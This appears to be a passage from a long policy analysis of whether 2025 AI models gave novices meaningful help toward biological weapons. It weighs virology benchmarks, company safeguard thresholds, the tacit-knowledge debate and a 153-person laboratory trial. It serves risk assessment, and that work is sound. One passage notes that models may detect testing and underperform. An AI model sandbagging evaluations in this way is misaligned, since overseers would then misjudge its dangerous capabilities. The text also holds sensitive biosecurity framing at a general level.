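Epoch AI's chart of scores on eleven biology and chemistry tests shows the same pattern across the field. The tests range from university-level biology questions to cloning problems, and the results come from Lennart Justen's 2025 comparison of models on biology benchmarks and a 2025 report by Dev and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research institute. In early 2023 models mostly scored below the human experts, but by mid-2025 they had clearly passed them on most of the tests and were approaching perfect scores.

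A newer RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examined individual tasks with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The report found that many tasks were no longer informative. A smaller group of hard tasks still distinguished between models, and recent progress was concentrated in these tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average over a whole benchmark can hide that progress because scores on the easy questions barely change.

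The VCT has lasted longer. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, about eight points above o3's result a year earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model published that November, still includes the test. But GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took it, so the human baseline is no longer a useful reference point.

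### Scores before and after the decisions

Models had passed the expert average well before either company tightened its protections:

| Release | Model | VCT score | Developer's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | ASL-2 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | 33.6% | ASL-2 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 43.8% | Below High |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Above 22.1% | ASL-3 |
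| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | 41.4% | High |

Cai says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, that even GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, matched the median virologist. Nobody knew this at the time, and SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says the team had not expected to find that models had begun to overtake experts a year earlier. Writing hard questions and recruiting virologists to answer them takes months, and developers were releasing models faster than that. The forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, which announced the results, cites this delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release.

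The companies had the VCT results by early 2025, because Chow reports that the test's developers sent them months before publication. Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 3.7 at ASL-2, although the model had outscored the expert virologists, and OpenAI released o3, the highest scorer, without classing it as High. Neither company can have thought that outscoring virologists on this test was enough to put a model over its threshold.

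Reported VCT scores rose from 27% to 34% to 44% between June 2024 and April 2025 with no obvious break, so the test gives no reason to pick May, July or August 2025 as the moment when the risk changed. If anything, the results suggest that the companies did not act too early. If expert-level troubleshooting is enough to require stronger protection, they acted about a year late.

When the results came out, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *TIME* that it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. All three decisions came within that period. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary Hendrycks wrote with Laura Hiscott for AI Frontiers, warned that the dangerous capabilities people had been waiting for "may be arriving now".

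OpenAI told *TIME* that o3 already had safeguards against biological misuse, including a system that blocks harmful outputs, and that these had caught 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology in a thousand hours of red-teaming. The change from o3 to ChatGPT Agent was therefore smaller in practice than one would expect from the labels, although the High label also brought security obligations.

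### Why low scores reassure more than high ones

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on WMDP is better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. The companies' rule-out tests have the same asymmetry.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a new model could significantly help novices. A model that could help would pass a certain benchmark 95% of the time, and a model that could not would pass 60% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it could help falls from 20% to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%. Now suppose that models improve in general, and 90% of those that could not help novices pass too. A pass then raises the chance from 20% to only 21%, which hardly justifies running the test. Saturation is the extreme case, in which nearly every model passes.

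The VCT is harder than WMDP, so a good result on it should count for more. But its questions clearly state the relevant conditions and list the possible answers, which a novice would have to work out in practice. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice that anything is wrong, or may leave out the one detail that matters when describing the problem to a chatbot. Cai mentions a related limit, that the VCT tests a single exchange and not a conversation. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this could make the result too high or too low, because people can also question a model for hours and correct its mistakes.

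Low scores are reassuring only if the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. SecureBio's testing of GPT-5.5 included an example from Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about especially dangerous human pathogens and over half of those on a molecular biology test. On the questions it answered, Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5, a model released almost a year later. The comparison may overstate Opus 4's ability, since the questions it answered could have been easier. But anyone who counted its refusals as wrong answers would have badly underestimated what it knew.

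Trivial faults can have the same effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer format, so the marking software treated clear answers as missing.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic used the expert average, 22.1%, as its VCT threshold for ruling out ASL-3, although its policy is about help for people with basic training. Novices with only the internet scored about 5% in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A model that scored 15% would stay under Anthropic's threshold but score about three times as high as the novices it might help. No one derived the 22.1% from the amount of help that would make an attack more likely, although experts are a natural comparison for a test of expertise.

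### The place of benchmarks among other evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks against the complaint that they do not measure what matters. It ranks the evidence on AI and biological weapons in four tiers:

1. theoretical arguments, including expert interviews and forecasts;
2. evaluations of models, most of which are benchmarks;
3. trials that measure how much AI helps people with real laboratory work;
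4. actual attacks or near misses involving AI.

Evidence from the higher tiers is more convincing but harder to obtain, and nobody wants evidence from the top tier. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the test-tube experiments that come before clinical trials of a drug. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run again on the next model, whereas a laboratory trial with enough participants costs millions. Researchers might manage such a trial once a year, but developers release models every few months. If only trials counted as evidence, developers would have to make most release decisions without any.

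This is a good argument for running benchmarks, but it shows less about how much a company should infer from them. SecureBio acknowledges the difficulties. Developers may have an incentive to keep scores on dangerous abilities low, models may detect that they are being tested and perform below their ability, and leaked answers can raise scores. Abilities may also become useful quite suddenly, as happened when AI coding tools became good enough for everyday work, and a smoothly rising score would not predict this. SecureBio also has a commercial interest in benchmarks because it licenses its tests to AI companies. Even so, its leaders Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say in *2025 in Review* that it is an open question how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk.

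*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers to examine what these evaluations measure and how far their results are from an estimate of risk. Stephen Turner, of the University of Virginia, spent many years at Signature Science, the contractor that worked on biological tests for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

A simple formula gives an idea of the distance:

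extra expected harm = number of attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

A benchmark bears mainly on the middle term, the increase in the chance of success, and only indirectly. Estimating that increase from a VCT score requires knowing how much of the model's knowledge reaches the user, how often people fail because they lack that knowledge, and what else would stop them. The score contains almost no information about how many people would try or how much harm they would do. Forecasters have estimated the risk of an epidemic if AI reached a given level on the VCT, but their estimates rest on judgement about the same unknowns.

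*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), another review, similarly calls the gap between o3's 43.8% and the experts' 22.1% informative, but warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a laboratory. It also recommends checking whether models' scores come from shortcuts, such as patterns in the wording of the answers.

SecureBio proposes calibrating cheap benchmarks against expensive laboratory trials. Researchers would record where the AI's advice helped or misled people in a trial, then look for benchmark questions on which models succeed and fail in the same way. SecureBio calls such questions "correlates of uplift", after the immune measurements that vaccine researchers use to predict protection without waiting for people to fall ill. If the match were good, researchers could use a few large trials to interpret the benchmark scores of many later models.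 SecureBio considers only one trial so far large enough for this, and its results came out after all three decisions. In 2025 the companies knew quite precisely how their models compared with virologists on written questions, but had no measured way to estimate from those scores how much the models would help a novice in the laboratory.

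## Arguments over whether AI can replace laboratory experience

Without such a measure, people in 2025 could only argue about whether a model's knowledge would help a novice in practice. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found no good evidence that language models had raised the risk of a biological attack. But *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that three models from 2024 already had.

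The underlying dispute predates chatbots. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, criticised the belief that new techniques were "de-skilling" biology and so putting weapons within reach of amateurs. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a study of the same policy debate, found that analysts rarely mentioned tacit knowledge. One analyst who did mention it expected synthetic biology to make it unnecessary.

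### The case that the evidence was too weak

Peppin's 12 co-authors came from universities, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral. They argued that a claim about AI and biological risk needs a sound threat model (an account of how the AI would lead to harm) and a robust way to test it. They examined two threat models. In one, a language model helps someone gather information and plan an attack. In the other, specialised tools trained on biological data help someone design a harmful agent. The 2025 decisions mainly concerned help from language models.

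For information and planning, Peppin and colleagues found four published studies:

- Soice and colleagues (2023) had three small groups of students use chatbots to plan an attack. They concluded that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but no group worked with the internet alone, so the study could not measure uplift.
- RAND randomly assigned 45 people to teams that had either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The teams with a model did not produce significantly better plans.
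- OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and found no statistically significant uplift.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was statistically significant.

Gryphon Scientific took part in all of these except the student exercise. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded Anthropic's planning trial, so much of the early evidence and much of Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 came from related teams.

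Peppin and colleagues describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from a harmful intention through an idea, biological data and a live agent to its release. Information helps mostly at the start, and no one is harmed until somebody completes the physical stages, which require laboratory skill, equipment and materials. The researchers found no study of how information from a model affects those physical stages. They concluded that biological harm from AI was "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

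They discuss tacit knowledge only briefly. They cite a complaint that people commonly overlook its importance, and they quote OpenAI's 2024 assessment that its o1 models could not enable non-experts to create a biological threat because this "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

This is a fair account of a limited literature, but a study can miss real uplift and report no statistically significant effect. If OpenAI split its 50 biologists and 50 students evenly, with 25 of each using GPT-4 and 25 not, it had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in either group only if that improvement was at least about 0.8 standard deviations. OpenAI treated 0.6 as a large effect in its later quizzes with ChatGPT Agent, so the GPT-4 study could have missed a large effect among either the biologists or the students.

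The evidence was also becoming dated. When Peppin and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in Athens in late June 2025, their table still listed the same four studies, although Anthropic had published its planning trial of Opus 4 a month earlier. The difference between the groups in that trial was too large to be due to chance, so the trial was good evidence of uplift in planning, but it did not test the later stages of the chain.

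### The case that models had already raised the risk

Roger Brent, an academic, and Greg McKelvey of RAND released their paper on 12 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic's decision and five weeks before OpenAI's first. The final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, came out on 31 December. In their threat model, an AI model guides a motivated person through the technical work, including acquiring materials and carrying out procedures as well as planning.

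Critics question the assumption in OpenAI's assessment of o1 that the need for hands-on skill will stop a novice, whatever the model knows. Stephen Turner's essay *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that they then break this supposed barrier into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could describe each one. Tacit knowledge is by definition hard to put into words, so they argue that anything a model can explain was never truly tacit.

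Brent and McKelvey argue that laboratory experience isn't essential, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned mainly from the internet. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly solve unexpected problems. They consider his work more complex than the laboratory techniques for handling animal viruses. They also cite past efforts to document how to construct pathogens as evidence that people can convey such work in writing.

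From these examples they drew up a list of "elements of success", the things a person must get right in a technical project. They then questioned Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet about one test case, recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. They concluded that existing safety assessments underestimated the risk, partly because the benchmarks did not measure help to people who already had some skill.

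The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can master difficult work without a teacher. But the man did not use a language model, so his case shows how much someone could do with the internet alone, which is the baseline for measuring uplift. An argument for uplift must also assume that a model would have made him faster, or would help people succeed who would otherwise have given up. Both are plausible, but his case is not evidence for either. It is also a single success, and nobody knows how many similar people tried and failed.

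Chemistry may also be a poor guide to biology. Olvera points out in *Tacit Knowledge* that a trace of contamination a chemist could ignore may multiply in a living culture until it ruins the work. A beginner might not understand for weeks why the cultures kept failing.

The conversations with the models also don't show how often a novice would succeed with the models' help. An accurate description is useful to a novice who asks the right question, notices the relevant details, can tell good advice from bad and has the skill to carry it out. The two experienced researchers who questioned the models could do much of this themselves, and they didn't need to carry out the work to judge the answers. Their result does rule out the reassuring possibility that the models didn't know enough to help.

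### How quickly people learn laboratory skills

In October 2026, scientists at SecureBio tried to work out which kinds of tacit knowledge would hold a novice back. Their paper, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three kinds. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually don't. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as muscle memory. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a group that works together.

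They argue that how long a skill takes to learn matters more than whether anyone can put it into words:

| Skill | Time to learn, as SecureBio estimates it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
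| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living systems. In a later passage, which Turner reproduces in *October 2026 links* (2026), they estimate that people can learn many of the other skills involved in virus work in days and become competent within a few weeks, and add that imperfect technique can still give usable results. They object to policymakers treating inexperience as a barrier in itself, but do not claim that anyone with basic skills is ready to build a weapon.

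Their figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most biology students learn it with teachers, working equipment and samples that someone else has checked, so the number who succeed is weak evidence of how many would succeed alone and in secret. Still, many students learn basic hand skills in months, which is evidence against the claim that these skills take years to acquire.

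Olvera takes the opposite view of these skills. She writes that even moving small amounts of liquid depends on a feel that people develop through repetition and mentoring, and that students may need more than 50 attempts to get it right. A reader who had handled DNA commented on her essay that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination and an introductory course are enough for most of the work. The two accounts are compatible, because 50 attempts at a short task may take only a few days.

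Olvera's main historical example is also less about hand skill than it first appears. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and microbiologists, yet its attempt to spread a biological agent harmed no one. She says the group made mistakes at several stages and did not recognise them. A knowledgeable adviser might have corrected these failures of judgement in words. The case is therefore evidence that expertise matters, but weak evidence that a model could not supply it.

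This suggests that a novice might learn the hand skills through ordinary practice while a model supplied the judgement that takes years to develop. Neither paper considers this more worrying possibility in detail. Models had already outscored virologists on written troubleshooting questions. Anthropic's measure of uplift also allows an attacker up to a year, which is longer than SecureBio's estimates for the first three skills in the table. If an attacker has that long, help with adapting procedures and diagnosing unusual failures matters most.

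If people can learn hand skills in weeks without AI, a model can add little to that part of the work. Its uplift then depends on how good its judgement is and whether a novice can use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that models can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge, but does not treat the whole barrier as gone. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe says that how much expertise is irreducibly tacit is an open empirical question. He thinks the group's work so far suggests that scientists overestimate how hard it is to write down what they know.

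### Knowledge that belongs to a team

The best counterargument to these claims comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies the history of weapons programmes and whose earlier work Peppin and colleagues cite. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* does not respond directly to SecureBio's essay. In it, she accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side, but she denies that the rest is just a collection of tips that nobody has written down yet.

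She argues that some personal skill is unconscious, so experts cannot describe it. Other knowledge exists only in a team, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Organisations also have habits that help or hinder learning, and the secrecy of a covert programme tends to hinder it.

Her main evidence is a Soviet case in which an institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to achieve production. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years of experiments, and the result differed from the original. The staff were trained and had state support, so the case is strong evidence that instructions alone can be insufficient.

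The factory's experience is weaker evidence about a novice with a chatbot in 2025. The factory had to make a military weapon on an industrial scale, whereas an individual might attempt something much smaller. The staff also had fixed documents, but a model can respond to each new problem. It might do some of what the visiting scientists did, although it could not watch an operation and notice a mistake that nobody had mentioned.

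Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about checking advice is harder to answer. Someone who does not know the field well enough cannot tell when a model is wrong, and even correct instructions do not teach that person how to adapt them. Two later analyses of the same laboratory trial support different parts of the argument. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model, perhaps because demonstrations convey physical skills better than text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle.

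People with some training are better able to catch such errors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds, so a biology graduate who still needs help with unusual failures may be closer to the person it is meant to cover than someone who has never entered a laboratory.

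Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments examine only one stage of the work, although an attacker has to complete every stage. Her objection matters more under the main table's wording of Anthropic's threshold than under the appendix's wording, which a model could meet by helping with a single stage. Suppose a project has ten stages and a novice with a model has an 80% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all ten without a failure is only about 11%. If the novice notices every failure and can retry each stage once, the chance rises to about 66%. People who cannot tell that something has gone wrong fail at long projects much more often than people who can, so a model that reliably helped with diagnosis could have a large effect even if it taught no hand skills.

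### Equipment and materials

Even a capable novice needs a place to work and materials. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. That is a tiny share of humanity, but it is less reassuring as a count of people who could attempt an attack. One of their sources for this figure is Kevin Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Senate, which was a warning about proliferation. Their table of barriers also makes the work look easier than their text does. It rates the obstacles to making some classes of pathogen as medium, and for one class it lists only common skills and basic equipment.

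Li and colleagues had answered a similar objection when they published WMDP, arguing that automation, outsourcing and community laboratories might make equipment easier to obtain, and that some knowledge helps people get round shortages of materials. They also said that knowledge of more dangerous agents could raise the expected damage even if other obstacles remained. Brent, McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, go further. In a passage that Hiebert quotes in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, they say that barriers such as access to laboratories "are falling apart".

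Olvera is more cautious about the pace. Automated laboratories may eventually take over much of the skilled handling, but she says today's systems need experts to calibrate them for each new task. She also expects legitimate laboratories to refuse the most dangerous steps, though she acknowledges that this assumes regulation not yet in place.

Shortages of equipment reduce the total risk more clearly than they reduce uplift. If nine in ten would-be attackers cannot get the equipment they need, a model that doubles the chance of success for the rest still doubles the overall chance, though from a lower level. Anthropic's measure also assumes that the attackers have funding, so they would have less trouble getting equipment. Peppin and colleagues' point about equipment is therefore a stronger argument against a prediction of imminent attacks than against a finding that a model gives significant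 help.

### Whether the companies acted late or without enough evidence

If Brent and McKelvey are right, both companies acted late. Anthropic had offered the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet under ASL-2 for seven months before it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4. GPT-4o had been available for 14 months when OpenAI first used the High label. Llama 3.1 405B is a harder problem because Meta had released its weights and could not add protections to copies people had already downloaded. In the first version of their paper, Brent and McKelvey acknowledged that better benchmarks might already be too late to make a meaningful difference.

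Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, after the baseline years that both companies use to judge uplift. A new model that helped a novice no more than Llama did could therefore count as giving uplift under either policy, even though blocking its answers would take little away from an attacker, who could use Llama instead.

However, Brent and McKelvey's evidence does not show that the companies acted too late. Their title refers to an increase in risk, which could be small, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires significant help and OpenAI's requires meaningful help. The accurate answers that the 2024 models gave experts are a reason to suspect that the models gave novices that much help, but establishing this would require some measure of how often such answers lead to success.

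Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence could not prove that language models had made an attack more likely, but neither company claimed that it could. Anthropic's policy required it to show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, and small studies of older models could not show that. The weakness of the evidence, which was the sceptics' best criticism of the research, was therefore also a reason for Anthropic to apply ASL-3.

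The criticism from Peppin and colleagues applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic, because OpenAI's framework did not require it to treat a model as High when the model's risk level was undecided. They had recommended studying the whole chain of steps leading to biological harm and concentrating on models built for biology, which would have drawn attention away from a general product such as ChatGPT Agent. They had also written that models were unlikely to present a risk if they lacked specialised biological abilities and could not interact with other stages of the chain. ChatGPT Agent could browse the web and run code, which brought it somewhat closer to those stages, but it was no more able than o1 to do physical work.

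OpenAI argued that o1 was not dangerous because users would still need hands-on laboratory skill. The same reasoning would have applied to ChatGPT Agent, but it depended on novices being unable to learn that skill themselves, which neither OpenAI nor its critics had shown. Because students learn basic laboratory work quickly, OpenAI had good reason to stop relying on this argument.

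## Controlled trials of novices using AI models

Researchers can test directly whether a model makes up for a lack of experience by giving some novices an AI model and others only the internet, then counting how many in each group succeed. In the early trials, participants only had to write plans. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the best known of these trials, the 45-person RAND exercise that Peppin and colleagues later cited. Compared with the internet alone, one model slightly raised the teams' scores and another slightly lowered them. RAND concluded that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. The teams used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help, so the result partly reflects the safeguards. The models were also much weaker than those of 2025.

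Laboratory trials were rarer and smaller. In *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those who had a model did slightly better, but with only ten people, one unusually good performance could account for the difference. Wrong answers from the model also slowed some of them. Anthropic's laboratory pilot, with eight people, was no more conclusive.

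Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

### How the laboratory trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, reports that researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. Most were therefore slightly less qualified than a science graduate, Anthropic's example of someone with a basic technical background.

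An independent statistician assigned 76 of them at random to a group with the internet alone and 77 to a group with the internet and AI models. Between 26 June and 22 August, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, or 156 hours in all. They had five tasks:

- measuring out very small volumes of liquid;
- keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture);
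- assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning);
- producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself;
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

The researchers treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks, because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would have to do all three. They gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, so participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

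The researchers blocked the internet group's access to AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Neither group could email anyone or post questions on forums. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Claude Opus 4 was available throughout, and participants could use GPT-5 from its release on 7 August, which gave them 12 sessions with it. The paper's list of models does not include ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released three weeks into the trial.

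The trial is therefore more relevant to Anthropic's decision than to OpenAI's two, but it does not isolate the effect of Opus 4. Participants switched freely between models, and the Claude models together generated only about a quarter of the text, compared with 42% for OpenAI's models and 33% for Google's.

The models ran without safety classifiers, so safeguards are a much less likely explanation for poor results than in OpenAI's quizzes for novices. The tasks were also harmless enough that refusals were unlikely.

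Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, and staff from both companies helped with its design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before participants began work, so they could not choose a more convenient one afterwards. After the trial, they lowered the standard for success in virus production because the small quantities of DNA they had supplied made the original standard unrealistic, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group.

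### How many participants succeeded

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio, or the AI group's completion rate divided by the internet group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

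The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
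| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Cell culture provides the best evidence that the models helped. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 62.5% of the other group (P = 0.025). This comparison is less reliable because having a model might have affected who kept coming. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one would reach significance by chance. The AI group also completed cell culture about six days earlier on average, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four.

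Cell culture requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize unhealthy cells, which biologists usually learn from a colleague. Yet 55% of the novices who had only the internet managed to culture cells within eight weeks. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic laboratory skills quickly. It is better evidence than the number of biology graduates because these novices had no teacher.

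Most of the participants who failed on the main measure had trouble with other tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus but only 4 completed all three core tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the other 10 must have failed at cloning. In the internet group, 9 people produced the virus and 5 completed all three tasks, so cloning stopped only 4. If 3 of the 10 in the AI group had also succeeded at cloning, the AI group would have finished ahead on the main measure.

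The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed every step except the final step of cloning. Using a statistical model of how far each person got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. The AI group's lead on 21 steps is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps follow one another and a person who gets further in a task raises their group's completion rate at every step along the way. Still, the models do seem to have helped people get started and get further, even when they did not finish.

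### What the trial could have missed

When they planned the trial, the researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. Forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed, but only nine did across both groups, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.18.

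The researchers calculated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, meaning that AI doubled the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, or nine or ten people in the AI group instead of five. Tripling the odds would raise the rate to about 17%, and the trial would have missed an effect that large about a quarter of the time.

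A trial would need about 450 people in each group, six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, according to the standard formula for comparing two rates. Easier tasks or more time would reduce this number because more people would succeed.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one. This matters when a rule requires a company to show that its model is safely below a threshold. Neither company's policy defines "significant" or "meaningful" help numerically, although Anthropic did set numerical limits for its planning trial. A doubling would be acceptable under those limits. But if doubling a novice's chance of success counted as significant help under Anthropic's policy, even this trial could not have shown that Claude Opus 4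 was safely below the threshold.

### The pooled estimate and Anthropic's limits

To get more information from the data, the researchers later fitted a single statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They assumed that AI has a similar but not identical effect on each task, and that some people are generally more capable than others. The model moves each task's estimate towards the average, particularly where few people succeeded.

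This analysis estimates that AI multiplied the chance of completing the three core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). The estimate is above 1 even though the AI group had fewer successes, because the model includes the group's performance on individual tasks. For a typical task of the same kind, including one that the trial did not test, the estimated ratio is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. These figures are more precise than the main result, but they assume that the tasks are similar, and the researchers chose the analysis only after they knew how few people had succeeded.

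In Anthropic's planning trial, a ratio of 5 or more meant significant additional risk and a ratio of 2.8 or less meant acceptable risk. Even the top of the interval around 1.42 is below both limits, but the two ratios are not directly comparable. Anthropic's ratio compares average marks for a written plan that covers the whole process of acquiring a weapon, whereas 1.42 compares the chances of completing a single laboratory task.

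A ratio well below 5 for one task does not show that the ratio for a whole project is below 5, because small gains on single tasks can multiply. If a project had five tasks, each with a ratio of 1.42, and success at one did not affect success at another, AI would multiply the chance of completing the whole project by about 5.8 (1.42 to the fifth power). The gains did not multiply like this in the trial, where the estimate for three tasks together was 1.32. Cloning showed no gain, and the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks.

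Some tasks also limited how high the ratio could go. In cell culture, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded. For measuring liquids, the highest possible ratio was 1.3. It would be hard for an average that includes such tasks to reach 5, however good the models were.

The trial's main measure is a closer match, because Anthropic originally derived its limits for a trial of practical work. The measure's risk ratio had an upper bound of 2.62, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, chose a harmless virus and made the core tasks separate exercises, so participants could try to produce the virus without first succeeding at cloning. An attacker would have to obtain everything and make the stages work together, and Anthropic's measure allows up to a year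 rather than the trial's eight weeks. A model might help more or less under those conditions than it did in the trial.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

The cloning results at first looked like strong evidence that novices lacked hand skill. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task, and the researchers recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. These 56 seemed to know what to do, but only 12 of them (21%) completed the task.

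In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, at SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested the right pieces of DNA along with others, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

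Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not work and 17 had a workable plan but failed later. Choosing the pieces required no manual skill, since participants had the DNA sequences and could have worked out the answer at a desk. A language model ought to be especially useful for this kind of work.

The 41% success rate is probably the most that hand skill would have allowed, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, and some of the other 31 would have failed even with a good plan. But if all 31 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task. That would have made 25 out of 77, or 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. On this rough calculation, the models' help with cloning would have gone from useless to substantial with no improvement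 in participants' hand skills.

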